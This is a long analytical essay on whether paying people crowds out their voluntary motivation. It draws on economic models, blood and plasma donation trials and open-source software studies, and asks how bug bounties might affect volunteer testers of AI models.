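Frey brought the psychologists' idea into economics and tried to say when payment would do harm. Frey and Jegen set it out in a short model. Let P be how much somebody does, such as hours of careful testing, and let E be the strength of an outside intervention, such as a reward. The tester gets a benefit B from the work and bears a cost C. He stops at the point, P\*, where one more hour would cost him as much as it gave him. When the developer raises E, his hours change by

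dP\*/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP)

The denominator is positive because each extra hour is more tiring and less rewarding than the last, so the sign of the numerator determines whether the reward raises or lowers the tester's hours. C_PE is how the reward changes the burden of working one more hour. It is normally negative, since money makes up for some of the trouble, and this raises hours. B_PE is how the reward changes what the tester gets out of the work in that hour. It is zero in standard economic models. If it is negative, the reward crowds out his motive, and his hours fall when this loss is larger than the reduction in burden. If it is positive, the reward strengthens his motive, which is called crowding in, and both effects raise his hours.

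The algebra doesn't determine the sign of B_PE. Frey argues that it depends on how people see the reward. The motive weakens if they feel controlled by the reward, because they stop regarding the work as their own or take the offer as a sign that nobody appreciated the work they were already doing. If they feel supported by it, their self-esteem and sense of freedom grow, which strengthens the motive.

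This reasoning can easily become circular, because anyone can label a reward "controlling" after seeing that it backfired. A fair test has to sort the cases in advance. Frey and Jegen describe one by Barkema, who studied 116 managers at Dutch firms. The prediction was that supervision would do the most harm when it was personal. Closer monitoring went with longer hours when a distant parent company did it, but with shorter hours when the manager's own chief executive did. Monitoring by a board of directors, which falls somewhere in between, had no clear effect. This fits the prediction, though a chief executive may also keep a closer eye on managers who were already slacking, which would produce the same result.

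Rewards other than money can also be supportive. Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack, in *A Field Experiment on Incentives for Prosocial Tasks*, worked with a public health organisation that recruited hairdressers and barbers in Lusaka, Zambia, to sell condoms. They randomly assigned people to a volunteer contract, a small financial reward, a large financial reward or a non-financial reward of stars on a public display. People offered stars put in the most effort, and the financial rewards did not appear to crowd out concern for the cause. This result deserves more weight than one from a puzzle session because it comes from real work over a long period, although hairdressers are used to selling things and may find a sales commission normal.

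Stars can also backfire. Frey and Jegen retell the story of a girl in a violin class who, after she began to get gold stars for time spent practising, stopped trying new and difficult pieces and played easy ones she already knew. This is an anecdote, but a bounty based on the number of reports would reward the same behaviour. In *Policy consequences of pay-for-performance and crowding-out*, Frey (2017) still warns charities that rely on volunteers to be very careful about paying for performance, but the Lusaka experiment suggests that his warning is too broad.

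### Too little money

Deci studied how payment changes people after it ends, whereas Gneezy and Rustichini studied what happens while the offer still stands. This difference in timing is an example of how psychology and economics built up separate literatures, to which the survey *Theory and evidence in psychology and economics about motivation crowding out* attributes part of the long disagreement over crowding out.

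Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a 50-question quiz on which scores depended mostly on effort. Everyone got 60 shekels for turning up. One group of 40 got nothing more, and the other groups got 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. In a second experiment, high-school students collected for charity door to door in pairs, with 30 pairs in each of three groups. Pairs in the first group were unpaid, those in the second got 1% of what they collected, and those in the third got 10%.

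| Experiment | Payment | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz | None | 28.4 correct answers |
| Quiz | 0.1 shekels per answer | 23.1 |
| Quiz | 1 shekel per answer | 34.7 |
| Quiz | 3 shekels per answer | 34.1 |
| Collection | None | 239 shekels collected |
| Collection | 1% | 154 |
| Collection | 10% | 219 |

In both experiments, the people paid the lowest rate did worst. At that rate, a perfect score on the quiz would have earned only 5 shekels. Higher pay improved the results, but even the collectors paid 10% did no better than the unpaid pairs.

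The drop from no pay to low pay is less certain than the averages suggest. If the offer had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about nine times in a hundred for the quiz and ten times in a hundred for the collection. Researchers usually want fewer than five. Much of the drop came from people who gave up. Eight of the 40 students on the lowest rate answered nothing correctly, against four of those without pay, and nine of the 30 pairs on 1% brought back nothing, against three. When Gneezy and Rustichini excluded everyone with fewer than 16 correct answers, the averages were 33.1 without pay and 30.7 with low pay, a gap that could easily be chance. In the collection, though, quitting does not explain the whole drop, because the ten best pairs on 1% averaged 316 shekels while the ten best unpaid pairs averaged 439. The journal version, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay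 at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), reported the same overall pattern.

Their explanation is that any offer of money changes how people see the arrangement. People see the quiz as a challenge and the collection as a good deed until they are paid, when each becomes a job, and 0.1 shekels an answer is low pay for a job. A sum that isn't small in itself can have the same effect if it is small compared with whatever else is at stake. They suggest that a professor who got an extra $200 a month for moving to a smaller office might be more annoyed than one who moved for no extra money.

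People don't expect a small payment to worsen performance. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as employers who would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer from a quiz-taker. The employers could keep the whole shekel or give the quiz-taker 0.1 shekels of it as an incentive. Of the 53, 46 chose to pay, even though quiz-takers offered that amount did worse on average than those offered nothing.

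Researchers have since repeated part of a related experiment by Heyman and Ariely with 3,302 people, and found that people generally expect higher pay to attract more help. But they asked about expected willingness to help, and the 46 would-be employers' expectations were wrong. A proper test of the small-payment result would have to offer people money and observe what they do.

Offering more money doesn't always make people more willing. Frey and Jegen describe a survey in a Swiss region that was a possible site for a nuclear waste store. When the interviewers mentioned no money, 50.8% of residents said they would accept the store. When they mentioned compensation of 2,500 to 7,500 francs per person each year, acceptance fell to 24.6%, and it was no higher for larger offers than for smaller ones. The offers were substantial, since the median household in the survey earned 5,250 francs a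 month. People may have taken a generous offer as a sign of how dangerous the store would be. They also didn't lose any money by saying no to an interviewer, so the drop might have been smaller in a real vote.

### What other people will think

All these explanations assume that money changes how people feel about the work. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole showed that payment can backfire even without such a change. In their model, people care about the cause as much as before, but payment changes what others can conclude from a good deed.

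Each person decides how much to contribute so as to make the following as large as possible:

(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + x·[γ_a·E(v_a | a, y) − γ_y·E(v_y | a, y)]

- a is the amount the person contributes, such as hours spent testing, and C(a) is what it costs in time and effort.
- y is the payment for each unit of a.
- v_a is how much the person values contributing for its own sake, and v_y is how much he values money.
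- E(v_a | a, y) is observers' best guess at v_a once they have seen a and know y. E(v_y | a, y) is their best guess at v_y.
- γ_a is how much he wants to look public-spirited, and γ_y is how much he wants not to look greedy.
- x is how visible the contribution is.

The part before the square brackets is ordinary economics, and the part inside them is reputation. Observers can see a and y but not v_a or v_y. Without payment, somebody who tests for hours must value testing more than somebody who doesn't, because love of money can't explain the difference. With payment, a devoted tester with no interest in money may put in the same hours as an indifferent one who badly wants it. Observers can't tell them apart, so both get the same middling reputation.

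Bénabou and Tirole work out how much of the signal survives. Suppose v_a and v_y are unrelated and each follows a bell curve, with standard deviations σ_a and σ_y. When somebody contributes more than observers expected, the share of the surprise that they put down to devotion is

ρ(y) = 1 / (1 + y²·σ_y²/σ_a²)

If people differ as much in their love of money as in their devotion (σ_y = σ_a), observers attribute all of the surprise to devotion when y is 0, half when y is 1 and a fifth when y is 2.

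To get the average contribution, suppose that costs rise as C(a) = k·a²/2, where k sets how quickly effort becomes painful, and that nobody minds looking greedy, so γ_y is zero. Then

average contribution = (v̄_a + v̄_y·y)/k + μ_a·ρ(y)

where v̄_a and v̄_y are the averages of v_a and v_y, and μ_a is x times γ_a. More pay raises the first term and lowers the second. In one of the cases that Bénabou and Tirole plot, v̄_a is 4, v̄_y is 3, k is 1, σ_y is a fifth of σ_a, and μ_a is 44. The average contribution is then 48 with no payment and about 49 when y is 1. It drops to 40 when y is 6, and doesn't get back above 48 until y is nearly 13. The units mean nothing in themselves, but the shape matters. Here it is the middling payment that does the damage.

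Tiny payments can also do damage if people mind looking greedy. Starting from zero, the effect of the first bit of payment is v̄_y/k − μ_y·(σ_y/σ_a)², where μ_y is x times γ_y. The second term is large when people differ a lot in how much they want money but little in how devoted they are. Accepting even a token sum then makes a person look greedy. This could produce something like the drop in Haifa even if nobody felt insulted.

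The same equations apply to someone who tests alone. People remember what they did but forget why, so an unpaid weekend of testing can later reassure someone that he cares, while a paid weekend reassures him less. Bénabou and Tirole say that a Swedish experiment with blood donors closely matches their predictions.

### A bounty that leaves people worse off

As a simplified example, suppose 50 people report flaws in a chatbot without pay, 40 of them because they are concerned about safety. Anyone who assumes that a person who reports flaws is concerned about safety will be right 80% of the time. The developer then opens a bounty, and 50 more people join for the money. Since 40 of the 100 reporters are now concerned about safety, the same assumption is right 40% of the time.

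Suppose a good name is worth $200 times that share to a concerned tester. It was worth $160 to her before the bounty and is worth $80 now, so she has lost $80. If the bounty pays $250 but the developer accepts only one report in five, she can expect $50 per report. She is $30 worse off than when nobody paid her, although she enjoys the work and worries about safety as much as before. To leave her no worse off, the developer would have to accept 32% of her reports or pay $400 for each one it accepts.

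She will keep reporting flaws despite being $30 worse off if she would have done it for much less. Only those who were close to giving up will leave. But each departure reduces the value of a good name for those who remain. If ten concerned testers leave, 30 of the remaining 90 reporters are concerned, and a good name is worth about $67 instead of $80.

The example also leaves out people who never report anything, whose reputation changes too in the full model. When reports are paid, someone who still doesn't report looks less public-spirited than before, because even the reward didn't persuade him. The tester cares about how much better she looks than he does, and that gap may shrink by less than $80.

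### Whether AI testing fits

None of these experiments involved people who look for flaws in AI models, so applying them means checking whether the same conditions hold.

The loss of motivation Deci described occurs only when people already enjoy an activity and expect a reward for it. Both conditions hold here, since most of the testers Inie and colleagues interviewed enjoyed what they did, and developers advertise their bounties. But nearly everyone in the laboratory could earn the reward, whereas very few people have earned anything from OpenAI's safety bounty. Someone who has never won a bounty will find it hard to believe that he tests for the money. He might still come to see testing as a way of trying to win, but for now the risk is probably greater for the small number of regular bounty hunters than for the wider group of hobbyists.

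Whether a bounty feels controlling depends on its terms. A public one is fairly easy to ignore. The invitation-only biology programmes are more controlling, because the developer chooses the questions and approves the people. Free access to a model is closer to what Frey would call support, especially if the tester can decide how to use it.

The sums are small enough to worry about. If a finding takes sixteen hours, roughly the average for Anthropic's invited testers, OpenAI's minimum reward of $250 works out at about $16 an hour, or $3 an hour if only one report in five succeeds. That is poor pay for a professional penetration tester. But a hobbyist can ignore the bounty and keep posting screenshots, whereas the students in Haifa could not return to the unpaid version of the quiz once they had heard the offer. A low reward might therefore simply attract nobody.

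Payment can blur a tester's reputation only if an audience sees who finds flaws but can't tell who did it for money. The testers on Twitter and Discord had an audience, but readers have no reason to suspect payment for most of what they post, because the main bounties don't cover it. Readers could more plausibly suspect payment for posts about hijacked agents.

The effect of payment also depends on what testers want to be admired for. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people want to look generous, but many of the interviewees wanted credit for being clever or hoped the work would get them a job. Payment doesn't damage a reputation for skill. A $50,000 reward for a universal jailbreak is better evidence of skill than screenshots of unpaid jailbreaks, so it may well strengthen the motive of a tester who wants to show what he can do.

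## What blood donation shows

Economists began arguing about crowding out because of *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where blood banks relied mostly on paid donors. Researchers have since tested his ideas on many thousands of real donors. Giving blood isn't fun, so these studies reveal little about whether payment makes an activity less enjoyable. They are more useful for understanding testers who look for flaws because they worry about harm, or because they like to be seen as people who do.

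### Titmuss and his critics

Titmuss thought payment would make the blood supply less safe. A donor who needs the money has a reason to hide an illness that might get him turned away, while an unpaid donor loses nothing by admitting it. Titmuss had reports from American doctors of paid donors who had concealed infections and drug addiction. According to *Not All Incentives Wash Out the Warm Glow* (Costa-Font, Jofre-Bonet and Yen, 2011), he also argued that hepatitis from transfusions was less common when the blood came from unpaid donors.

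Researchers disagree about what Titmuss claimed would happen to the blood supply. Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, say he argued that payment might reduce the number of donors. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, call this a common mistake. On their reading, he predicted that paid blood would cost more per unit, because of waste and administration, but never said that the total supply would fall. The two readings are compatible if altruistic donors give less but people who want the money make up the difference.

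His evidence that payment changes donors' motives was weak. He cited a survey from the Soviet Union, which had introduced payments. Only 72% of donors said they would carry on if the payments stopped, and only half said they would give as often. But people who had started giving for the money would answer the same way, and the survey didn't show what anyone had felt before the payments began.

The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow replied in 1971 and 1972. As Costa-Font and colleagues summarise their argument, the effect of a price adds to the effect of altruism. If 100 people give blood without payment and a payment attracts 30 more, the blood bank has 130 donors, because the payment gives the first 100 no reason to stop. In Frey's model, this assumes that B_PE is zero. Another economist, Kessel, added in 1974 that blood banks could protect quality by screening the blood they bought.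 According to *A fair exchange*, an article on kidney donation, Becker and Posner also objected that the United States was collecting more blood per person than Britain at the time. That is a fair point about the total, but the two countries differed in too many ways for it to establish how payment affects altruistic donors.

### A bus outside the lecture hall

Mellström and Johannesson found that nobody had tested the claim about supply on people making a real decision, so they tested it on 262 students in Gothenburg, none of whom had given blood in the previous five years. After a nurse gave a short talk, the researchers randomly assigned the students to three rooms and gave each student a written offer to take a bus to the hospital for the health examination that Sweden requires of new donors. The examination and journey would take about half an hour in total. The researchers offered students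 in the first room no payment for going and those in the second 50 Swedish kronor, or about $7. They offered students in the third room the same amount, which they could either keep or give to a children's cancer charity.

| Students who agreed to the examination | No payment | SEK 50 | SEK 50 to keep or give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38 of 89 (43%) | 28 of 85 (33%) | 39 of 88 (44%) |
| Women | 28 of 54 (52%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 26 of 49 (53%) |
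| Men | 10 of 35 (29%) | 13 of 35 (37%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |

The drop from 43% to 33%, the result people usually remember from this experiment, wasn't statistically significant. If payment had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 24 percentage points to a rise of almost 5.

The experiment was too small to detect a ten-point drop reliably. Suppose payment really does reduce sign-up from p₁ = 0.43 to p₂ = 0.33. The number of people needed in each group is

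n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, measured in standard errors, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it. The part in square brackets is 0.245 + 0.221 = 0.466, which measures how much individual answers vary. Dividing that by 0.10² and multiplying by 7.84 gives 366 people per group. Mellström and Johannesson had fewer than 90 per group, so their chance of detecting a drop of this size was only a little better than one in four. Their overall result therefore neither confirms nor refutes Titmuss.

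The fall among women, from 52% to 30%, was significant (p = 0.024), and so was the recovery when they could give the money away (p = 0.020). But the researchers acknowledged that they decided to compare the sexes only after seeing the results. They tested two effects in each sex, and the simplest correction for four comparisons requires a p-value below 0.0125, which neither result meets. A significant result for women and a non-significant one for men also don't prove that the sexes differ. When Mellström and Johannesson tested that directly, the difference between men and women in the effect of payment was not significant (p = 0.074). Niza and colleagues report that larger studies did not find the same difference between the sexes.

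Some features of the experiment may have hidden a real effect, though. All the students got two lottery tickets for turning up, which may have attracted people who like rewards. The ethics committee also insisted that they be told beforehand that the study was about attitudes to blood donation, so those who came were unusually willing to give. However, none of the students who turned down the SEK 50 mentioned the money when asked why. The money may not have mattered to them, or they may have been unwilling to admit that it did.

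Of the 39 people who signed up in the third room, 29 gave the money to charity. Mellström and Johannesson point out that a student in the second room could have done the same with his SEK 50 afterwards, so if money simply reduces the wish to help, the sign-up rate should have been as low in the third room as in the second. Bénabou and Tirole's image model can explain the difference, because giving the money away restores the donor's evidence of good character. But the overall gap between the two rooms, 33% against 44%, was not statistically significant either.

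### Gift cards from the Red Cross

Lacetera, Macis and Slonim worked with the American Red Cross to run a field experiment far larger than the one in Gothenburg. They offered some people who had given blood before a gift card worth $5, $10 or $15 for coming to a particular blood drive. Some drives advertised the card, others handed it out as a surprise, and others gave nothing. The surprise cards help to separate the effect of an offer from the effect of a gift, because people who didn't know about the card couldn't have come for it.

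The advertised rewards brought in more donors, and larger rewards brought in more than smaller ones. Lacetera and colleagues also found that the rewards did not increase the share of ineligible donors. According to Niza and colleagues, blood centres rejected 0.12% of donations at the drives that advertised a reward and 0.14% at those that did not.

Part of the increase came from donors who switched from neighbouring drives that offered no reward, and more donors switched when the gift card was larger.

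People did not seem to give less once the rewards had ended. Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* summarises a review in *Science* by the same three economists, who found no effect on donations after a temporary reward. If payment had replaced donors' own reasons for giving, as Deci's theory suggests it might, donations should have fallen below their old level.

The Red Cross experiment is far stronger evidence than the Swedish one, but the two don't directly conflict. The Red Cross gave gift cards to people who already had a record of giving blood, while the Swedish researchers offered cash to people who had not given recently. A gift card may seem more like a thank-you than cash does. In a survey of 467 donors in an Italian town, described by Niza and colleagues, donors said they would stop giving if they got €10 in cash, but not if they got a voucher for the same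 amount. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior, but the trials don't rule out that cash is worse than a gift card.

A rise in turnout also doesn't prove that motives were unharmed. By Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's definition, crowding out has occurred if a $15 card brings in fewer people than the money alone should have, and nobody knows how many people the money alone should bring in. A blood bank can ignore the question as long as it gets more blood, and so could a developer that only wants more reports.

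### Why the reviews disagree

Niza and colleagues found only seven randomised trials and could combine five of them. Offering a reward multiplied the odds of donating by 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.63. Their conclusion that rewards had no impact is too strong, because the interval includes some large effects. If 43% of people would sign up without payment, as in Gothenburg, the interval implies that between 41% and 55% would sign up with payment. A drop to 33% is well outside that range, so the Swedish result, even if it is real, is unlikely to be typical.

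The combined figure of 1.22 also depends on which Red Cross gift card the calculation uses. Replacing the $5 card with the $10 card raises it to 1.33, and using the $15 card raises it to 1.85, although in both cases the interval still includes the possibility of no effect.

Their figure for cash alone looks wrong. Only one of the five combined trials paid cash, and that must be the Swedish one. They report that cash multiplied the odds by 1.14, but 28 of 85 with cash against 38 of 89 without gives an odds ratio of 0.66. The ratio for the group with the charity option is 1.07, so they may have used the wrong group. Correcting this would bring the combined estimate closer to no effect.

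The economists' review in *Science* seems to show the opposite. Of the 19 kinds of reward it covered, from gift cards to a day off work, 18 increased donations, and the exception was a free cholesterol test. The results differ partly because the review in *Science* included observational studies, which Niza and colleagues left out. In such studies, a reward can look effective only because the blood drive was popular. The review also counted how many rewards worked, whereas Niza and colleagues averaged their effects. Several modest increases can each count as a success even when the average effect across trials is uncertain.

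More trials have not resolved the matter. Irving, Harris and colleagues (2020) reviewed 28 trials in *A systematic review and network meta‐analysis of incentive‐ and non‐incentive‐based interventions* and found no evidence that money raised donations, though with considerable uncertainty. They treated payments of all sizes as equivalent, which would hide the pattern that the Red Cross found. Their clearest result was that asking people to donate worked. A telephone call roughly doubled the odds of donating, and a letter followed by a call tripled them. Longpre and colleagues learned that many researchers who find model flaws have never heard of the developers' reporting channels, so telling them about those channels might also get more reports than a small reward would.

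Regular donors may also respond differently from occasional ones. Costa-Font and colleagues describe a study by Goette and Stutzer in which lottery tickets increased turnout among people who rarely gave blood but had no effect on frequent donors, perhaps because they were already giving as often as they could. If volunteer testers are similar, a small reward would mostly attract people who test occasionally, and regular testers would do about as much as before.

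The evidence on quality is thinner. Of the two trials that measured it, the Red Cross trial found no harm, and the other found slightly more rejected donations when donors were offered a cholesterol test. Both trials involved existing donors, whereas Titmuss worried mainly about the new donors payment would attract. Observational studies have found more infections in blood from paid donors. Titmuss may have been right that payment can attract riskier donors, even if it doesn't make existing donors less honest.

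### Paid plasma next to unpaid blood

In most of these trials, the people offered money were the same people who might have given without it. AI testing is different, because some testers are paid while others volunteer. The closest comparison is blood plasma, the liquid part of blood. In some countries, companies that make medicines from plasma pay people for it, while hospitals depend on unpaid donors for the whole blood used in transfusions. If paying for plasma discouraged people from giving blood, blood donations should fall when a paid plasma centre opens nearby.

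Many blood services expect payment to crowd out unpaid donation. *The blood feud* (Jaworski, 2025) quotes warnings from the World Health Organization, the European Blood Alliance and the American Red Cross that paid plasma will "compromise", "erode" or even "cannibalize" unpaid blood collection. Physicians quoted in the Texas Medical Association's *Paying Plasma Centers Proliferate as Volunteer Blood Donors Dwindle* also fear that the two will conflict.

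English and Jaworski (2020) tested this in *The Introduction of Paid Plasma in Canada and the U.S.*, using the opening of Canada's only three paid centres. They compared the change in blood donations where a centre had opened with the change elsewhere over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that donations would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups of cities. They found no decrease in blood donations, either overall or among young donors, and even a small increase. They got the same result for American cities where paid centres had opened.

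A related study, *Is Paid Plasma Crowding Out Voluntary Blood Donations?*, found that the increase was 80 to 100 blood donations for every 1,000 additional plasma donations, though the effect varied between cities. The plasma centres may have made people think about giving blood, or the blood services may have campaigned harder once they had a competitor. Blood services benefit either way, but the increase is a spillover from the payments themselves only if the first explanation is right.

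The findings come from only three centres, which were in Winnipeg, Saskatoon and Moncton, according to The Conversation's *Not compensating Canadian blood plasma donors means potentially risky reliance*. One unusual year in one of those cities could noticeably change the result. Jaworski also discloses consulting fees from CSL Behring, which makes medicines from plasma, and travel support from Grifols, which collects it. These ties don't justify dismissing the findings, but they make evidence from other researchers more valuable.

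Some of that evidence comes from the Czech Republic, where companies began paying for plasma in late 2006. Jaworski reports that plasma donations increased sevenfold between 2007 and 2010 while blood donations held steady. These totals could hide many people switching between the two, but in a 2019 study Lejdarová and colleagues followed individual donors in Brno, where a public service collected blood and a company collected plasma. At first, more people switched from blood to plasma than the other way. By 2012 this had reversed, and in the end more people had switched from plasma to blood.

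The plasma centre in Brno diverted some donors, and this took years to reverse. It had attracted students and other people aged 18 to 25, who came for the money or out of curiosity. Once they were older and had steady jobs, they increasingly preferred the public collector, partly because its donors got a tax benefit. That benefit makes Brno an imperfect test of payment against volunteering, but the case suggests that people who start for money can later move to work that pays them less directly.

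Paid plasma donation and unpaid blood donation also attract different people. Dooley and Gallagher (2021), in *Blood Money*, found that people who sell plasma in the United States tend to be young, with low incomes and poor credit scores. When a plasma centre opened nearby, young borrowers' enquiries about payday loans and use of them fell by 13–18%. In one survey cited in *Help Is in Your Blood*, only 23% of paid plasma donors said they would give without the money. A centre that recruits mainly from this group takes few donors from the blood service.

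### How finding flaws differs

Whether the plasma result carries over to AI depends first on whether paid and unpaid testers are different people. To some extent they are, since professional bounty hunters can come from ordinary software security without ever having tested a chatbot for fun. But several of the volunteers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed already worked in security, and some hoped to be hired. Developers also look for people with a record of finding flaws, and volunteers are the obvious candidates. Brno is probably a better guide than Canada to AI testing in its early years.

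The body also limits how often people can give blood, so payment can't divert much of a donor's time. Sweden asks its donors to give three or four times a year, whereas an AI tester can spend every free evening on bounties instead of volunteer research. Payment could therefore divert much more effort in AI testing than in any of the blood studies.

Drawing testers away from other work could also do more harm than drawing donors away from other blood drives. When a Red Cross donor goes to a different drive for a gift card, the hospital gets the same pint of blood. When a tester stops trying to make a homework assistant write essays and switches to paid work on biology jailbreaks, the developer gets a different kind of finding, and perhaps nobody tests the homework assistant. Testers also compete with each other in a way that donors don't. A second pint of blood is as useful as the first, but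 a tester who reports a jailbreak that someone else has already reported may earn nothing for the work.

Other differences suggest that payment is less likely to crowd out volunteer testers than blood donors. People regard blood as a gift, so an offer of money can seem out of place, but companies have paid people to find faults in software for years. A loss of reputation might explain the Swedish result, but this matters less to testers who want to be known for their skill, because being paid doesn't make them look less skilled.

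Firefighting is closer to testing than blood donation is, in that it takes training and skill. Jaworski notes that volunteers still make up about 70% of firefighters in the United States and Canada, although American cities have employed paid ones since 1853. Volunteers mostly serve places with too few fires to justify a salary. This shows that paid and unpaid people can do the same skilled work for a long time, at least when they cover different places, but not how many people stopped volunteering where a city began to pay.

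## What open-source software and online reviews show

Volunteer testers have more in common with people who write open-source software (code that anyone may read, use and change) than with blood donors. The work takes skill and can take a whole weekend, everyone can see who did it, and in many projects salaried programmers work next to hobbyists. Programmers also file public reports of faults in each other's code, much as testers do with models. But open-source volunteers can copy the code and carry on if they lose control of a project, whereas testers depend on access to a model that belongs to the developer.

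### Do paid programmers enjoy the work less?

Omidmand and Nosratabadi pooled 41 studies of why people contribute to open-source software and similar projects, such as online contests and citizen science. Their main analysis covers 29 samples totaling 9,632 people. Most studies asked people about their motives in a questionnaire and compared the answers with how much each person contributed. The results are correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link.

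Three predictions follow from the theory that money displaces enjoyment, and Omidmand and Nosratabadi checked each one.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment is less closely linked to effort where there are rewards | r = 0.10 with rewards, 0.51 without |
| People who are paid, or who value money, enjoy the work less | r = +0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.34) |
| The link between money and effort varies more from study to study than the link between enjoyment and effort | Variance of 0.027 for money, 0.055 for enjoyment |

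Omidmand and Nosratabadi don't accept the first result as a valid test of crowding out, although it looks like strong evidence. Only four samples came from settings without rewards, and three of those came from one article on citizen science, where a contribution can take minutes. The gap may simply reflect differences between citizen science and programming.

The second result is the most direct test, and it contradicts the theory, because people who were paid or wanted money enjoyed the work slightly more. But the correlation is weak, at 0.21, which means that being paid or wanting money statistically explains about 4% of the variation in enjoyment. Some of the correlation may also come from the questionnaires, since people who readily agree with one statement about their motives tend to agree with others.

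The third test is indirect. If a payment can feel controlling in one project and supportive in another, its link with effort should vary between projects. The estimated variation was smaller for money than for enjoyment, but the confidence intervals overlap so much (0.010 to 0.116 for money, 0.026 to 0.145 for enjoyment) that either link could be the more variable.

Omidmand and Nosratabadi conclude that there is no sign of money displacing enjoyment. They add that most of the studies questioned people only once, so a change within each person can't be ruled out. They suggest as an explanation that firms hire volunteers who already enjoy the work. Suppose programmers rate their enjoyment at 6 out of 10 on average. A company hires several who rated it 9, and after a year on a salary they rate it 8. A survey would show that paid programmers enjoy the work more than unpaid ones, even though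 the salary had lowered each hire's rating by a point.

The type of payment seems to matter. Being paid correlated with effort at 0.34, while expecting or wanting money correlated at only 0.17. The link between money and effort was also stronger in open source (0.32) than in other settings (0.05), though only three samples came from those other settings. Omidmand and Nosratabadi think this is because open-source programmers' pay is usually a salary, which gives them time to contribute, while a contest rewards only its winner. If so, a contract would increase a tester's hours more reliably than a bounty.

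Their results also suggest that asking volunteer testers whether they would carry on after a bounty opened may be a poor way to predict whether they would. The wish to help others correlated at 0.53 with people's stated intention to keep contributing, but at only 0.21 with what they contributed. Public-spirited people may well intend to continue and then not find the time.

### Apache and Rust

In 2006, Roberts, Hann and Slaughter published a study of programmers on the Apache projects, which include a widely used web server. According to Omidmand and Nosratabadi, the study found that pay and status raised contributions, that intrinsic motivation didn't, and that pay did not undermine the programmers' motivation. This is somewhat stronger evidence than a single survey because the researchers followed the projects over time. But Apache gives its contributors formal ranks, so a programmer could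 earn a salary and still gain standing among peers. A safety tester who signs a non-disclosure agreement may have to give up that standing to get paid.

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?*, examined eleven years of code changes that 4,117 people made to the programming language Rust, and identified 250 of those people as paid by one of 55 companies. Among the most active contributors, the typical paid programmer made 10.5 sets of changes a month and the typical volunteer made 4.4. Less active paid and volunteer contributors made changes at almost the same rate.

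The less active paid programmers, however, did somewhat different work from volunteers. New features made up 28.6% of the typical paid programmer's changes and 20.0% of the typical volunteer's, while volunteers spent more of their effort improving existing code. Companies presumably pay for the features they need. If paid programmers replaced these volunteers one for one, Rust would get more features and less upkeep, a loss that wouldn't show up in a simple count of contributions. The most active paid programmers did not favor features in this way. Some of them may have had employers who let them work on whatever they thought Rust needed.

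Zhang and colleagues found that paid programmers had nearly five times volunteers' odds of becoming long-term contributors, after allowing for factors such as how much they did in their first month. The researchers had expected paid programmers to leave sooner, since a company can lose interest in a project. A secure income may have kept them contributing. But two of the volunteers surveyed pointed out that people often become long-term contributors first and get paid later, which would produce the same result.

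Of the 48 volunteers who answered that survey, 33 agreed that paid programmers contribute more often, mostly because they have more time. Only seven thought them less likely to stay for the long term. A few were disdainful, writing that paid people do the boring work or "lack personal attachment". Twenty-one believed that paid programmers submit larger pieces of code, but this was true only among people who had contributed once. Zhang and colleagues call these views prejudices. They did not ask whether anyone had cut back because of paid colleagues, so the survey can't show a spillover.

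Rust has had a serious dispute over the role of companies, though. In September 2021 a prominent member of its core team called for "a serious conversation about Amazon's involvement", and several core developers reportedly left because of it. The whole moderation team resigned that November, although it gave a different reason, that the core team answered to nobody. Amazon's critics were worried about who controlled the project, and might have been just as worried if its programmers had been unpaid.

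Volunteers can also lose out even if their feelings about the work don't change. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of company-run projects in which volunteers waited an average of 11 days for a decision on their code, while employees waited two. Volunteers also had far more of their code rejected. Employees may know better what the company wants, so these differences don't prove unfair treatment, but long waits would discourage most hobbyists.

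### Donations on GitHub

GitHub, the most popular website for hosting software projects, has let people donate to individual programmers through GitHub Sponsors since May 2019. Donations have reached $100 million, according to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*. The programmer chooses what to work on, so a sponsorship is more like a small grant than a bounty. But some programmers promise their sponsors something in return, such as giving priority to the faults a sponsor wants fixed.

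*Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) covers 8,028 programmers who had signed up to receive donations. They made slightly more commits (saved batches of code changes) in the days after their first donation than in the days before. The difference, measured by Cliff's delta, was 0.025, which means that if you picked one programmer's figure from after the donation and another's from before, the later figure would be higher only 2.5 percentage points more often than it would be lower. By convention, anything under 0.147 is negligible. Commits had drifted up before the donation, but they drifted down slightly over the next six months.

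That drift is weak evidence of crowding out. The analysis had no comparison group of programmers who received nothing, and people probably attract sponsors when they are unusually busy, so their activity would likely fall somewhat anyway. Shimada, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *GitHub Sponsors*, found that sponsored programmers were more active than those who had looked for sponsors without success, but that could be because donors choose active people.

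In the survey for *Who, What, Why and How?*, half of the programmers who had signed up for sponsorship said it motivated them fully or a great deal, yet their output barely changed. Only a fifth were satisfied with the amount they got. Among those who had not signed up, 38% said one reason was that they don't contribute for money. Payment seems most likely to put these people off, and a study of sponsored programmers leaves them out.

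Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, did more to identify cause and effect. They used data on about 100,000 GitHub users to compare programmers who signed up for the scheme with others who had been similarly active before it began. After the launch, those who signed up created 54% more new projects each month relative to the comparison group. Signing up guaranteed no money, and only about a third of them ever got any. The chance of a sponsorship seems to have encouraged people to do more public work, although those who signed up may already have been planning to.

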